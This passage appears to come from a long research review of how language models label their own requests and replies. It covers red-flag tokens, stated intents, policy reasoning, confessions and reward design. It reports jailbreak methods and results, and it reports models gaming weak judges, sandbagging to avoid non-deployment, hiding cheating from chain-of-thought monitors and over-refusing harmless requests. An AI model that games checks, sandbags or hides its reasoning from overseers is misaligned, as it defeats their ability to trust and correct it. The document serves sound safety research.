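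The second term raises the loss if the flag changes the rest of the reply. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the words the new model predicts after the flag with the words the original model predicts at the same point without a flag.

The third term is another KL divergence, between the new and the original model on harmless conversations. It discourages the new model from raising flags on them or otherwise changing its responses to them. The researchers weighted this term by 8, the flag loss by 3 and the term for the text after the flag by 1.

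They trained three small open models this way: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5. Software monitored the flag's probability throughout the reply and raised an alarm if it passed a threshold, even if the model never wrote the flag. The threshold was 0.001 for Llama and Phi and 0.01 for Mistral. If the flag had a probability of 0.001 at each of 200 tokens, it would appear in only about 18% of replies, so an overseer who logged only the written text would miss most of them. The method therefore requires access to the probabilities, which a model's provider has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

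The main test combined 159 harmful requests that were not in the training data with four families of attack. Pre-filling attacks write the start of the model's reply. Sampling attacks repeat a request until the model complies. The other two are an automated attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, and a gradient-based attack by someone with access to the model's weights. Xhonneux and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold.

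The models with the flag stopped nearly all pre-filling and sampling attacks, did very well against the rewriting attack and improved somewhat on the original models against the gradient-based one. Their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Adversarial training, the main competitor, trains a model to refuse even under attack. It made the models refuse more harmless requests, lowering their scores on a test of such requests by 4%, and on Llama it mostly failed against pre-filling. Once an attacker has written "Sure, here is how" at the start of the reply, a model trained to refuse has little defence left, but the flag can still rise at the next word.

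Because refusals and flags both count as successes, the headline scores don't measure how much the flag contributed. The comparison with the original models suggests that the flag caught many replies those models would have let through. The evidence on false alarms is thinner because the researchers measured them on only 159 harmless prompts, 40 of which imitated the wording of harmful ones. Even if none of these prompts had caused a false alarm, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 2%, or about 1,900 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 texts.

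Two further tests covered conditions that were absent from the training. The researchers had trained the models only on single exchanges, so they added a harmful request to the end of each of 50 harmless conversations. The flag's probability rose just as strongly after long conversations, of up to about 2,000 tokens, as after short ones. In the other test, an attacker used a fine-tuning service to train Llama on about 100 harmful examples and remove its safety training. The researchers had stored the flag's training in a LoRA module, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. When they attached the module to the corrupted model, the flag again separated harmful from harmless replies well, though some trade-off between missed harm and false alarms remained. Combining it with a module from adversarial training worked better than using either module alone.

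### Judging the request or the answer

The model predicts a refusal token from the request x alone, with probability p(ℓ | x). It predicts a red flag from both the request and the part of the reply already written, so it has more evidence and can correct an early mistake. But if the provider shows each word to the user as the model writes it, a flag at the fiftieth word comes after the user has seen the first 49. Xhonneux and colleagues assume that the provider can check each part of the reply before sending it. For an agent, the equivalent would be to check each command before it runs.

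To measure the effect of position, they included a version of their own flag that always comes first in the reply, as a refusal token does. It was only marginally worse than the movable flag against most attacks, but clearly worse against the gradient-based one. It also did poorly after the fine-tuning attack. Their paper describes first-position tokens as significantly less efficient at detecting harm, which fits those two tests better than the rest. The fixed flag still stood for harm, so the comparison tests only position and doesn't show how a true refusal token, trained on the model's own behaviour, would have done.

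The gap may be small partly because the movable flag also reflects whether the request is harmful. Its training usually begins at the first word of the reply, so the model learns to raise the flag's probability before it has written anything. The researchers noticed that this also made the flag more probable in refusals, where the request is harmful but the reply is not. For Mistral, they avoided this by starting the training 16 tokens into the reply.

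Other researchers have tried different positions and roles for the label. Xhonneux and colleagues mention one method that puts a harmful-or-harmless tag at the end of the reply, where it can reflect the whole text but can no longer change it. In another, the model writes a "reset" token partway through its reply and then refuses, so the label can appear at any point and still affects what the model writes next.

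### Steering the answer or leaving it alone

A refusal token is supposed to have as much causal use as possible, whereas the second loss term for red flags pushes their causal use towards zero. A model that minimises this term continues in the same way whether or not the flag is there. Under a jailbreak, a red-flag model that works as intended therefore labels its reply harmful and keeps writing it. Its label-action gap is large by design, and all of the protection comes from the software that reads the flag.

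Red flags have some practical advantages over refusal tokens. *Refusal Tokens* showed that blocking a refusal token makes a model refuse less, whereas an attacker who suppresses a red flag gets past the monitor but doesn't weaken the model's existing refusals. A false alarm also does less harm. A mistaken "refuse" usually spoils the reply, but after a mistaken flag the software can still send the text to a second check. However, the flag doesn't help anyone who runs the model without the software.

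Xhonneux and colleagues also argue that refusal tokens make a model less useful, because training with them includes no term that keeps the model close to the original. The benchmark results don't support this. In *Refusal Tokens*, the average score on general benchmarks was 0.616 without the token and 0.620 with it. In the red-flag experiments, models with the first-position flag scored about the same as the original models.

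Neither experiment tested whether the labels are sincere, because neither compared the token with the model's activations. Xhonneux and colleagues write that their training lets a model learn the concept of harmfulness explicitly, but their evidence shows only that the flag rises where it should. On much of their test, a flag that responded to the typical style of a jailbroken reply could also rise where it should, although the 40 harmless prompts with harmful-sounding wording rule out a flag that responds only to such wording.

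The red-flag training would complicate such a comparison because, in half of the training steps, the researchers stopped the words after the flag from attending to the request and to the earlier part of the reply. The model had to predict those words from the flag alone, which forced it to store information about the harmful text in its activations at the flag's position. A probe there might therefore find a detailed record of the request that the training created, even if the model did not represent this information before it was trained to flag.

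## Experiments with labels written in words

An overseer who sees a refusal token learns that the model is about to refuse and, at best, which of five kinds of refusal to expect. A label in words can describe what the user wants or identify the rule the request would break. It takes up tens or hundreds of tokens before the answer, so it can also influence the answer more than a single token can. However, it has no single probability that software can compare with a threshold.

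### Asking for the intent

The simplest way to get a label in words is to ask for one. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) prompted models twice for each request. They first told the model to identify the request's essential intention, focusing on safety, ethics and legality, without answering yet. They then told it to answer with that intention in mind and to follow its safety rules strictly. They reasoned that most jailbreaks hide a harmful question in a role-play or an invented scene, which distracts the model from the question.

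The method needs no training, and it worked well against the jailbreaks of early 2024. On Vicuna 7B, an open model with little safety training, it cut the average success rate of five attacks from 79.0% to 2.9%. Zhang and colleagues also tried the prompt from Phute and colleagues' experiment, which only asks the model to judge whether the request is harmful. With that prompt, the rate was 48.6%. Part of the difference may come from the safety reminder in the second prompt of intention analysis. On DeepSeek 67B, a reminder without any stated intent lowered the rate from 60.0% to 5.4%, and intention analysis lowered it only slightly further, to 3.7%.

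The training also made some models worse at answering ordinary questions. In a standard comparison of general answers, Llama 3 8B's win rate dropped from 78.8% to 69.6%, although Vicuna 13B's rose slightly.

Zhang and colleagues also found the method somewhat robust to errors in the stated intention. This is good for safety, but it makes the label harder to use as an explanation. If a model misdescribes a request and refuses anyway, something other than the description must have contributed to the refusal, such as the request itself or the reminder about safety rules.

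### Training a model to write the intent

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state the intent of every request. Their method, Intent-FT, starts from pairs in an existing dataset, each made up of an openly harmful request and a disguised version of it. A larger teacher model receives both. (The paper names DeepSeek-V3 as this model in one place and GPT-4.1 in another.) Writing as the student model, the teacher explains how the disguised request relates to the harmful one and ends with a sentence stating the main intent. It then writes a safe reply.

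The student sees only the disguised request and learns to write the teacher's explanation between an opening and a closing tag, followed by the reply. It therefore has to infer from the disguised request what the teacher already knew. Yeo and colleagues mixed 100 of these examples with harmless requests at a ratio of 1 to 5. For each harmless request, the teacher wrote a short, neutral description of the intent and then an ordinary answer.

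When the model is in use, software adds the opening tag to the end of every request, so the model always begins by writing an intent. This is especially useful against pre-filling, because the model still writes an intent after the attacker's opening words. The model also has a standing instruction to work out the intent and follow safety guidelines.

The test used 100 harmful requests. A judge model scored the harm in each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. In the PAIR attack, a second model rewrites the request in 15 parallel attempts over three rounds, and one success is enough. The adaptive attack combines a hand-written template with a string of text that it changes over up to 1,000 tries. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

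| Model | Attack | No defence | Intent prompted | Intent trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pre-filling | 41% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful fine-tuning | 71% | 62% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Adaptive | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Pre-filling | 56% | 36% | 3% |
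| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful fine-tuning | 70% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Adaptive | 63% | 48% | 0% |

The "prompted" column shows results for the method of Zhang and colleagues, which did much worse against attackers who could keep trying, particularly on Qwen. Training helped in every row, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against the trained Qwen on about half of the requests, and PAIR succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini on 40%.

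The results against the adaptive attack may also overstate how well the method works. The attack normally uses the probability of a compliant first word to guide its search. A trained model always starts by stating an intent, so Yeo and colleagues had to make the attack search for replies without refusal phrases instead. An attack designed for models that state an intent first might succeed more often.

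It is harder to tell how much of the protection comes from the intents. Ordinary safety training, on openly harmful requests followed by refusals, left Llama at 98% under PAIR. But that training lacked both intents and disguised requests, and the absence of either could explain the difference. The closest thing to a proper control is a larger experiment on a version of Llama that had only been pre-trained. The researchers trained it on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, with and without intents. The version with intents was much less harmful under PAIR and refused fewer harmless requests.

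Yeo and colleagues also varied the number of disguised requests in the smaller training set. Without any, Llama learned to state intents from harmless examples alone and remained easy to jailbreak. About 60 were enough for a strong defence. Training a model to state intents therefore gives little protection unless the training also includes examples where harmful intents lead to refusals.

The results for harmful fine-tuning support the same conclusion. In one published example, the prompted Llama described the intention as harmful and then gave the harmful answer, which is a label-action gap. For every defence, Yeo and colleagues had mixed ten safe examples into the attacker's data. For the models trained on intents, those examples included an intent before the refusal, which may be why the link between label and action survived.

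### Leaving out the verdict

The text between the tags describes the user's goal but doesn't have to include a verdict on whether the request is safe. Yeo and colleagues considered adding a verdict but decided against it because a wrong one would affect the answer. A model that had just labeled a harmless request as harmful would probably refuse it, which is the drawback of high causal use.

The researchers measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam. After training, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of these requests than they had with no defence. Prompting for the intent and ordinary safety training both increased refusals. These results fit the researchers' reasoning but don't test it, because a test would require a second model trained on the same data with a verdict added.

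The verdict often appears anyway, one sentence later. One user asked the trained GPT-4.1 mini to write a defamatory article about a US president, claiming that it was hypothetical and for research. The model stated that the user wanted a defamatory article "disguised as a hypothetical and educational exercise", closed the tag, and began its reply by calling the request harmful. A person reading this description in a log learns much more than they would from the word "harmful" alone. But software can't sort such descriptions by risk unless another model first scores them.

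### Whether the intents expose hidden harm

Yeo and colleagues tested whether the stated intents reveal what a jailbreak conceals by giving them to models without the training. They took the PAIR attacks that had already succeeded against each untrained model, added an intent that a trained model had written, and ran the attacks again. GPT-4.1 mini resisted nearly all of them, and Llama resisted many more than before. Intents written by one model also helped another model resist attacks.

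Qwen improved only a little, which the researchers attribute to its weaker safety training. If they are right, an accurate description of a harmful request leads a model to refuse only when the model has also learned to refuse requests of that kind.

In this test the request stayed the same and the added text changed the answer, so a stated intent can affect an untrained model. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers had selected attacks that worked with one exact wording, and almost any addition could break some of them. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length would show how many attacks fail for that reason. The test also doesn't show whether the trained model's own intents affect its answers, because it doesn't replace them.

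The same paper has some evidence on whether the intents are sincere. In many models, one direction in the activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and an attacker with access to the weights can disable refusals by removing it. In the models trained on intents, this direction was weaker and they still refused after it was removed, although a more forceful version of the attack worked on many requests. Harmful and harmless requests were still clearly separated in the trained Llama's activations, so the activations still encode the difference that the intents are supposed to describe. The experiment does not show whether each intent matches the activations for the same request.

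### A verdict at every step

*Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to verdicts. Its model reasons in steps before answering, and ends each step and the answer with a marker meaning "safe", "unsafe" or "rethink". Software hides from the user anything the model marks unsafe.

The training data came from a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out its reasoning for ordinary and harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 also assessed its own steps, but this mostly produced the "rethink" marker. Zhu and colleagues then had Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, tag every step. The model trained on this data therefore learned to reproduce Llama Guard's judgements while it reasoned.

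Two losses trained the student. The first was the usual one for fine-tuning, which made it imitate the reasoning and the markers. The second compared the probability of the right marker with that of its opposite. The paper writes it with logarithms and a sigmoid function, but it simplifies to

marker loss = −log [ p(right) / (p(right) + p(opposite)) ]

The loss is the logarithmic score applied to a choice between two markers. If the model gives the right marker a probability of 0.6 and the opposite marker 0.2, the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29. If the probabilities are swapped, the loss is 1.39.

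The researchers ran three attacks on six models. Averaged over all 18 combinations, the attack success rate was 61% with no defence and 5% after training. On four of the models they also removed parts of the method, which shows where the protection came from:

| Version | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 57% |
| Trained on the reasoning, without markers | 22% |
| Reasoning and markers, without the marker loss | 15% |
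| Full method | 7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the reasoning alone. Adding the markers and their extra loss blocked about two thirds of the attacks that still succeeded, but the effect varied widely. On Llama 3 8B, the markers barely helped against two of the three attacks. On Vicuna 7B, removing both the markers and their loss raised the success rate of a set of hand-written jailbreaks from 37% to 82%.

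A version of Llama Guard also judged the replies, so a model trained on Llama Guard's tags may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. On a second benchmark with a different judge, the two strongest attacks still succeeded about 10% of the time on average. The ablation compares models that were trained differently, so it can't show that a marker affects the reasoning after it. The extra loss could have made the model better at detecting danger internally without making it depend on the markers it writes.

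The markers in a log can also be misread, because they apply to the model's own text and reflect the request only indirectly. In the paper's main example, a user asks how to hurt people. The markers go from "rethink" to "unsafe" to "safe", and the last one applies to the model's refusal, which is a safe reply. An auditor who counted only final markers would group this exchange with the harmless ones.

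Zhu and colleagues' results on over-refusal are mixed, although they conclude that their method doesn't lead to it. Qwen and Mistral remained about as willing to answer harmless requests as before, while Llama and Vicuna tended to refuse more of them.

### Naming the policy

Another group of methods trains a model to recall a written policy and reason from it. These methods derive from *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models. Earlier methods used safety policies to decide which answers were good, and the model had to infer the rules from those answers. In deliberative alignment, the model also learns the text of the rules.

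The process starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. For each request, developers put the relevant part of the policy into the system prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples. Because the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the second model scores new replies against the policy.

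In an OpenAI example, a user sends a request in a letter-substitution code and tells the o1 model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought and finds a question about how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. It writes that it should check the policy, classifies the request as one that would facilitate wrongdoing, and refuses. The self-label is the policy category, which appears in the middle of the reasoning.

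OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and the leading models of two rivals, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in far more than its safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the policy reasoning contributed.

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test, with an open version of the data. The researchers wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harmful request, such as privacy and self-harm, and had GPT-4o assign each of about 41,000 requests to a category. DeepSeek-R1 then received each request with the matching policy and wrote its reasoning and a reply. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance of the rules cited and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and from these the researchers kept a balanced set of 1,000.

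Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models that already imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The share of harmful requests that received a safe reply rose by 40 percentage points on average, and scores on general reasoning tests fell by about one point. Training on an equally large sample from an older dataset, whose safety reasoning cites no explicit policy, gave results about 25 points worse. Roughly half of that advantage disappeared when they used examples with lower quality scores, so the filtering seems to have mattered about as much as the policies.

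They also deleted the reasoning from the training examples and kept only the replies. The table shows the share of safe replies.

| Model | Before training | Trained with reasoning | Trained on replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning model, Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Reasoning model, Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary model, Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
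| Ordinary model, Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The models that already reasoned before answering needed the policy reasoning, especially the smallest. The ordinary models did slightly better without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar style of reasoning disrupts what an ordinary model has already learned about safety. A model can learn to refuse these requests without ever naming a policy, so naming a policy before refusing is weak evidence that the policy caused the refusal.

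The safety scores also don't measure refusals of harmless requests, so a model could score well by refusing too much. All 1,000 training examples are harmful requests, and two of the trained reasoning models refused about 31% of borderline but harmless requests. As with refusal tokens, the model needed harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Adding as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones reduced these refusals to 22%, while the share of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

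In the later paper *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) are more sceptical about how deep such training goes. They used the same 41,000 requests to teach policy reasoning to six ordinary models, with several reasoning models as teachers. The students learned to reason like their teachers but still gave unsafe answers. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had received an unsafe reply on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. An overseer who sees one careful chain of thought followed by a refusal therefore can't assume that the next attempt will end the same way.

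The student's activations resembled those of the original model, before any policy training, more closely at the end of unsafe replies than at the end of safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose, from eight replies, the one with the least resemblance. This cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but also lowered scores on tests of maths and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%. The link between resemblance and unsafe replies is a correlation, but it suggests that the old behaviour persists under the new style of reasoning. It also fits evidence from interventions that safety training adds little real deliberation.

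### Reasons written for a known label

*Paved with True Intents* (June 2026) covers a simpler case, in which models serve as external classifiers that label requests but don't answer them. These classifiers take no action that a label could influence, but their results can show whether stating the intent makes the verdict more accurate.

Six university students wrote a one-sentence intent and a harm label for each of 1,275 requests. To find difficult requests, the researchers had trained three small classifiers and picked requests for which the classifiers' average uncertainty was high. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.668 on validation data when fine-tuned to write only the label, and 0.750 when it had to write the intent first.

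They also trained classifiers, the students, to write out their reasoning, using explanations from a larger teacher model. They gave the teacher the correct label and told it to explain why the label was right without mentioning that it had been given the label. In one version, the student learned the explanation and the label. In the other two, it also learned an intent, which came from either the teacher or the human annotators. They paired each of four teachers with each of three students, and a version with intents did best in nine of the twelve pairs.

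The best of these classifiers had an average F1 of 0.822 on five outside benchmarks. With the same teacher and student, replacing the human annotations with the original dataset's labels gave 0.800. Human labels without human intents gave 0.811, so better labels and human-written intents contributed about equally. Reinforcement learning gave 0.818, slightly below the best of these classifiers, when the reward depended only on the label, and 0.836 when it also depended on how well the intent matched the human one.

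The researchers warn against treating the teacher's explanations as faithful accounts of its internal reasoning. Intent-FT is similar, since its teacher already has the hidden request but writes as if it were working it out. In deliberative alignment, by contrast, the teacher has the policy but must reach the verdict itself. There is little to decide in the data of Wang and colleagues, though, because every request is harmful and comes with its category.

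What a student can learn from such explanations depends on how the teacher produces them. Suppose a teacher could write various explanations r for a request x whose correct label is y. By Bayes' rule, an ideal teacher that knows the label would write each explanation with a probability proportional to

p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

The first factor is how likely the teacher would be to write the explanation without knowing the label, and the second is how strongly the explanation leads to that label. An ideal teacher would thus produce the same explanations as one that reasoned without the label and threw away every attempt that reached a different label. Those explanations would be good training material because each one leads to the label.

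A real teacher differs most from this ideal on hard requests. If it would reach the correct label in only one of 100 unaided attempts, filtering out the incorrect attempts would usually leave no explanation, which would show that the request was hard. But a teacher that knows the label writes a confident explanation every time. The researchers deliberately chose hard requests, and even the human annotators agreed only moderately on the labels. The researchers instruct the teacher to include alternative interpretations, but its conclusion is fixed in advance.

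The student never sees the correct label before it writes, so it can't copy the teacher's procedure exactly. It could learn to examine the request through the explanation, which would then help to determine the label. It could also learn to guess the label straight from the request, write an explanation to fit the guess and then repeat the guess as its verdict. The training text and the logs would look the same in both cases. The second procedure is close to what the teacher did. Its explanation could still be sincere, since it may match what the student represents about the request, but it wouldn't affect the label.

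In some of the classifiers' mistakes, the label didn't follow from the stated intent. Given a request to impersonate a data scientist, the fine-tuned Llama described the intent as impersonating a data scientist and labelled it harmful. The version trained by reinforcement learning wrote the same intent and labelled it safe. The researchers think the first model based its label on a suspicious word in the request instead of its own description. When requests were disguised, the stated intent was often wrong. Asked to play a chemistry professor and describe an invented substance much like the poison ricin, the fine-tuned Llama repeated the cover story as the user's intent and labelled the request safe.

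The researchers also came close to measuring causal use of the intents. To build training pairs, they sampled ten different intents for each request from the fine-tuned model, fixed each one and had the model generate a label. Counting how often the label changed with the intent would complete the measurement, but they used the procedure to find bad intents to train against. The best model from this training had an average F1 of 0.812, up from 0.792, but ten repetitions with fresh samples averaged only 0.795.

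## What happens when correct labels are rewarded

The models in the last two sections learned to write labels mainly by imitating examples. With reinforcement learning, a model can also learn labels that no developer would have put in an example, if those labels earn a high reward. The most thorough test of such rewards was done on reports that a model writes after its answer.

### A separate reward for honesty

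OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write confessions. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A judge model then scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score is used only to train the confession, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a coding test and admits it therefore keeps the reward for passing the test and earns another for the admission.

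OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as reward hacking and scheming. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show how much of the misbehaviour the confessions revealed. Confessions would have revealed 90% of the misbehaviour if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, but only half if it misbehaved in 8.8%.

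Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what the training adds in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, using a newer version of the method. A judge sorted each confession by how clearly it admitted a specific kind of bad behaviour. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to write only that it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model already made few false confessions.

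### The weak-judge experiment

The judge is itself a model, so the trained model could learn to fool it. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One task was to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed almost every time it failed to meet the word counts.

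Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so the fake earns more on average. In its confession, the model might again fool the judge half the time by denying that it cheated. But it could instead admit to cheating and point to the line of code that proves it, which earns more if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time. An admission is easier to check than the original answer because the judge only has to verify one claim, rather than search for every possible fault.

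How well this argument holds depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. Suppose the judge scores a random 20% of reports wrongly. An honest report then earns the reward 80% of the time and a false one 20%, so honesty still earns more. Now suppose the judge always misjudges the same 20% of cases, perhaps because it can't recognise a subtle kind of cheating and marks any admission of it as an error. An honest model still earns 80% of the possible reward, but a model that writes whatever the judge will mark as correct earns all of it. Random errors average out over a long training run, but more training gives the model more chances to find systematic ones.

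The model can exploit such errors only if it can predict where the judge will be wrong. If it can't, an honest report backed by evidence is the safer choice. Developers can make prediction harder by giving the judge more computing time than the model. The model could still get more reward on average by hiding subtle cheating, for example if the judge would notice the cheating 1% of the time but misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time, and the penalty is the same for both.

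OpenAI's weak judge also made a systematic error by accepting the numbers in brackets as correct. But an admission that a sentence has the wrong length is easy to believe, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where the judge would reject a true confession.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much error in the reward a model can tolerate when it is trained on reasoning problems rather than labels. For a random share of the training problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing 30% did little harm in most settings. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% replaced, while Llama models did worse once 50% were replaced. On maths, Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it learned the wrong answers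 as easily as the correct ones. A developer who looked only at the reward couldn't have told which it was learning. The errors in this experiment fell on random problems, whereas a judge that mislabels every request of a certain type would give the model a consistent pattern to learn.

### Mistakes and motives

Most of the failures to confess happened when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its own mistake. Rewarding honesty can do little about this, since a model can't report an error it hasn't detected. Self-labels have the same limit when a disguised request misleads the model.

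In one test, the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or fail on purpose. Confession training made the model less likely to clearly admit that it had done this. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't mention that it had done so to stay below the limit. An overseer needs to know the reason, because wrong answers could also be honest mistakes. To find it, the overseer has to run an experiment, such as repeating the test without the warning about deployment.

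The confessions also follow a fixed structure, and Barak and colleagues expect them to miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought might reveal such problems by accident. A self-label with a fixed set of categories is even narrower than a confession.

### Labels that come before the answer

Developers can score a label separately from the answer, as OpenAI did with confessions. The case for expecting honesty is weaker for labels, though, because much of it rests on evidence that doesn't exist yet when the model writes a label. In a confession, the model can cite a sentence or a line of code from its answer, but in a label it can only cite the request. It can still support "harmful" fairly easily by quoting the suspicious part. "Harmless" means that nothing in the request is wrong, so to verify it the judge has to search the whole request for problems, which is the kind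 of task that confessions were supposed to spare the judge.

Putting the label before the answer also changes the incentives, because a label, unlike a confession, can affect the answer's reward. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Rahman and colleagues used, every token in a reply gets the same credit. Unless developers change this for the label tokens, training makes a label more likely when it leads to a well-rewarded answer, whether or not the label is correct.

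### Rewards that models gamed

When developers don't have correct labels, they might reward a model for being consistent. Rahman and colleagues tried this on reasoning problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem and earned a reward for every answer that matched the most common one. Only models with extra maths training benefited. A small Qwen model learning science improved at first but collapsed after about 500 training steps.

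By step 846, that model was answering 0 to unrelated problems. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about the top speed of a wheel. Its reward was perfect because all its attempts agreed. A model that labels requests could collapse even more easily. If it wrote "harmless" every time, its labels would always agree, and where harm is rare they would also look accurate.

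*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision closer to self-labelling, in which models given an image and a question had to choose whether to answer or refuse. The first reward depended only on the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusals. The second also gave credit for words that matched a reference answer. The third added credit for evidence from the image, which a simple program checked by looking for keywords. A much larger model, not used in training, then judged whether each reply did the task properly or exploited the reward. The table shows the share of replies it classed as reward hacking.

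| Model size (parameters) | Form only | With reference answer | With answer and keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

With the first reward, the models learned to refuse harmless questions. Crediting the right answer reduced these refusals at every model size. Crediting evidence made things worse again, because a model could satisfy the keyword check by naming objects without relying on what the image showed. A reward for stating a user's intent could fail the same way if the checker only looked for plausible phrases.

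On a separate task with charts, a vision model checked the evidence, and the same kind of credit lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the checker made the difference. They may be right, but the task also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The classifications in the table also come from a model, not people.

Larger models exploited the rewards less often, but the problem remained even in the largest model. With the first reward, 54.9% of its replies to the test items were worse than before reinforcement learning. With the second reward, replies improved on average, but 26.4% still got worse.

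### Penalties on reasoning

Developers may also want to penalise a model for writing something worrying. Baker and colleagues warned in March 2025 that this can teach a model to hide its reasoning. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a coding model receives a reward if its program passes the tests and a penalty if a monitor finds plans to cheat in its chain of thought. Such models tend to keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

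Not every reward on reasoning has this effect. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a reward for the reasoning text conflicts with a reward for the output if no text that scores well could accurately describe the computation needed for the output. The penalty for mentioning cheating conflicts with a reward for passing a test that the model can only pass by cheating. A reward for writing in capital letters wouldn't conflict with it, because the model could state in capitals that it plans to cheat. A reward for sound reasoning steps may even help, since sound steps also lead to better outputs.

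These predictions were tested on two tasks: putting backdoors in code and keeping track of coin flips. Monitors became much less effective when the rewards conflicted and stayed effective when they didn't. In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards was a seemingly harmless penalty on long reasoning. The model responded with abbreviations that made it unclear what it was reasoning about. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn from, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no hidden reasoning.

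Rewarding correct labels doesn't conflict with the reward for answers if the model can write "harmful" and still earn the full reward for its answer. A conflict arises if training penalizes the model for writing "harmful" but still rewards harmful answers, because the model then earns the most by writing "harmless" and answering. A developer could create this penalty by accident when trying to reduce false alarms.

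In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) instead encourage harmful reasoning. They argue that a model's safety reasoning can be a "rubber stamp" for a response it has already settled on. Their model, SEAR, is rewarded for exploring harmful ideas in some parts of its chain of thought and for returning to a safe answer in others. This training reduced refusals of harmless requests and helped against attacks that insert harmful reasoning. However, it could make monitoring harder, because a monitor for harmful ideas would probably raise many false alarms.

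### Training against probes

If a model can learn to write misleading text, developers might try to train its activations directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used activation probes as the only signal for making models safer or more honest. Each probe gives every token of the model's reply a score z, which is positive if the activations look harmful. With a single probe, the training loss is

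probe loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z)

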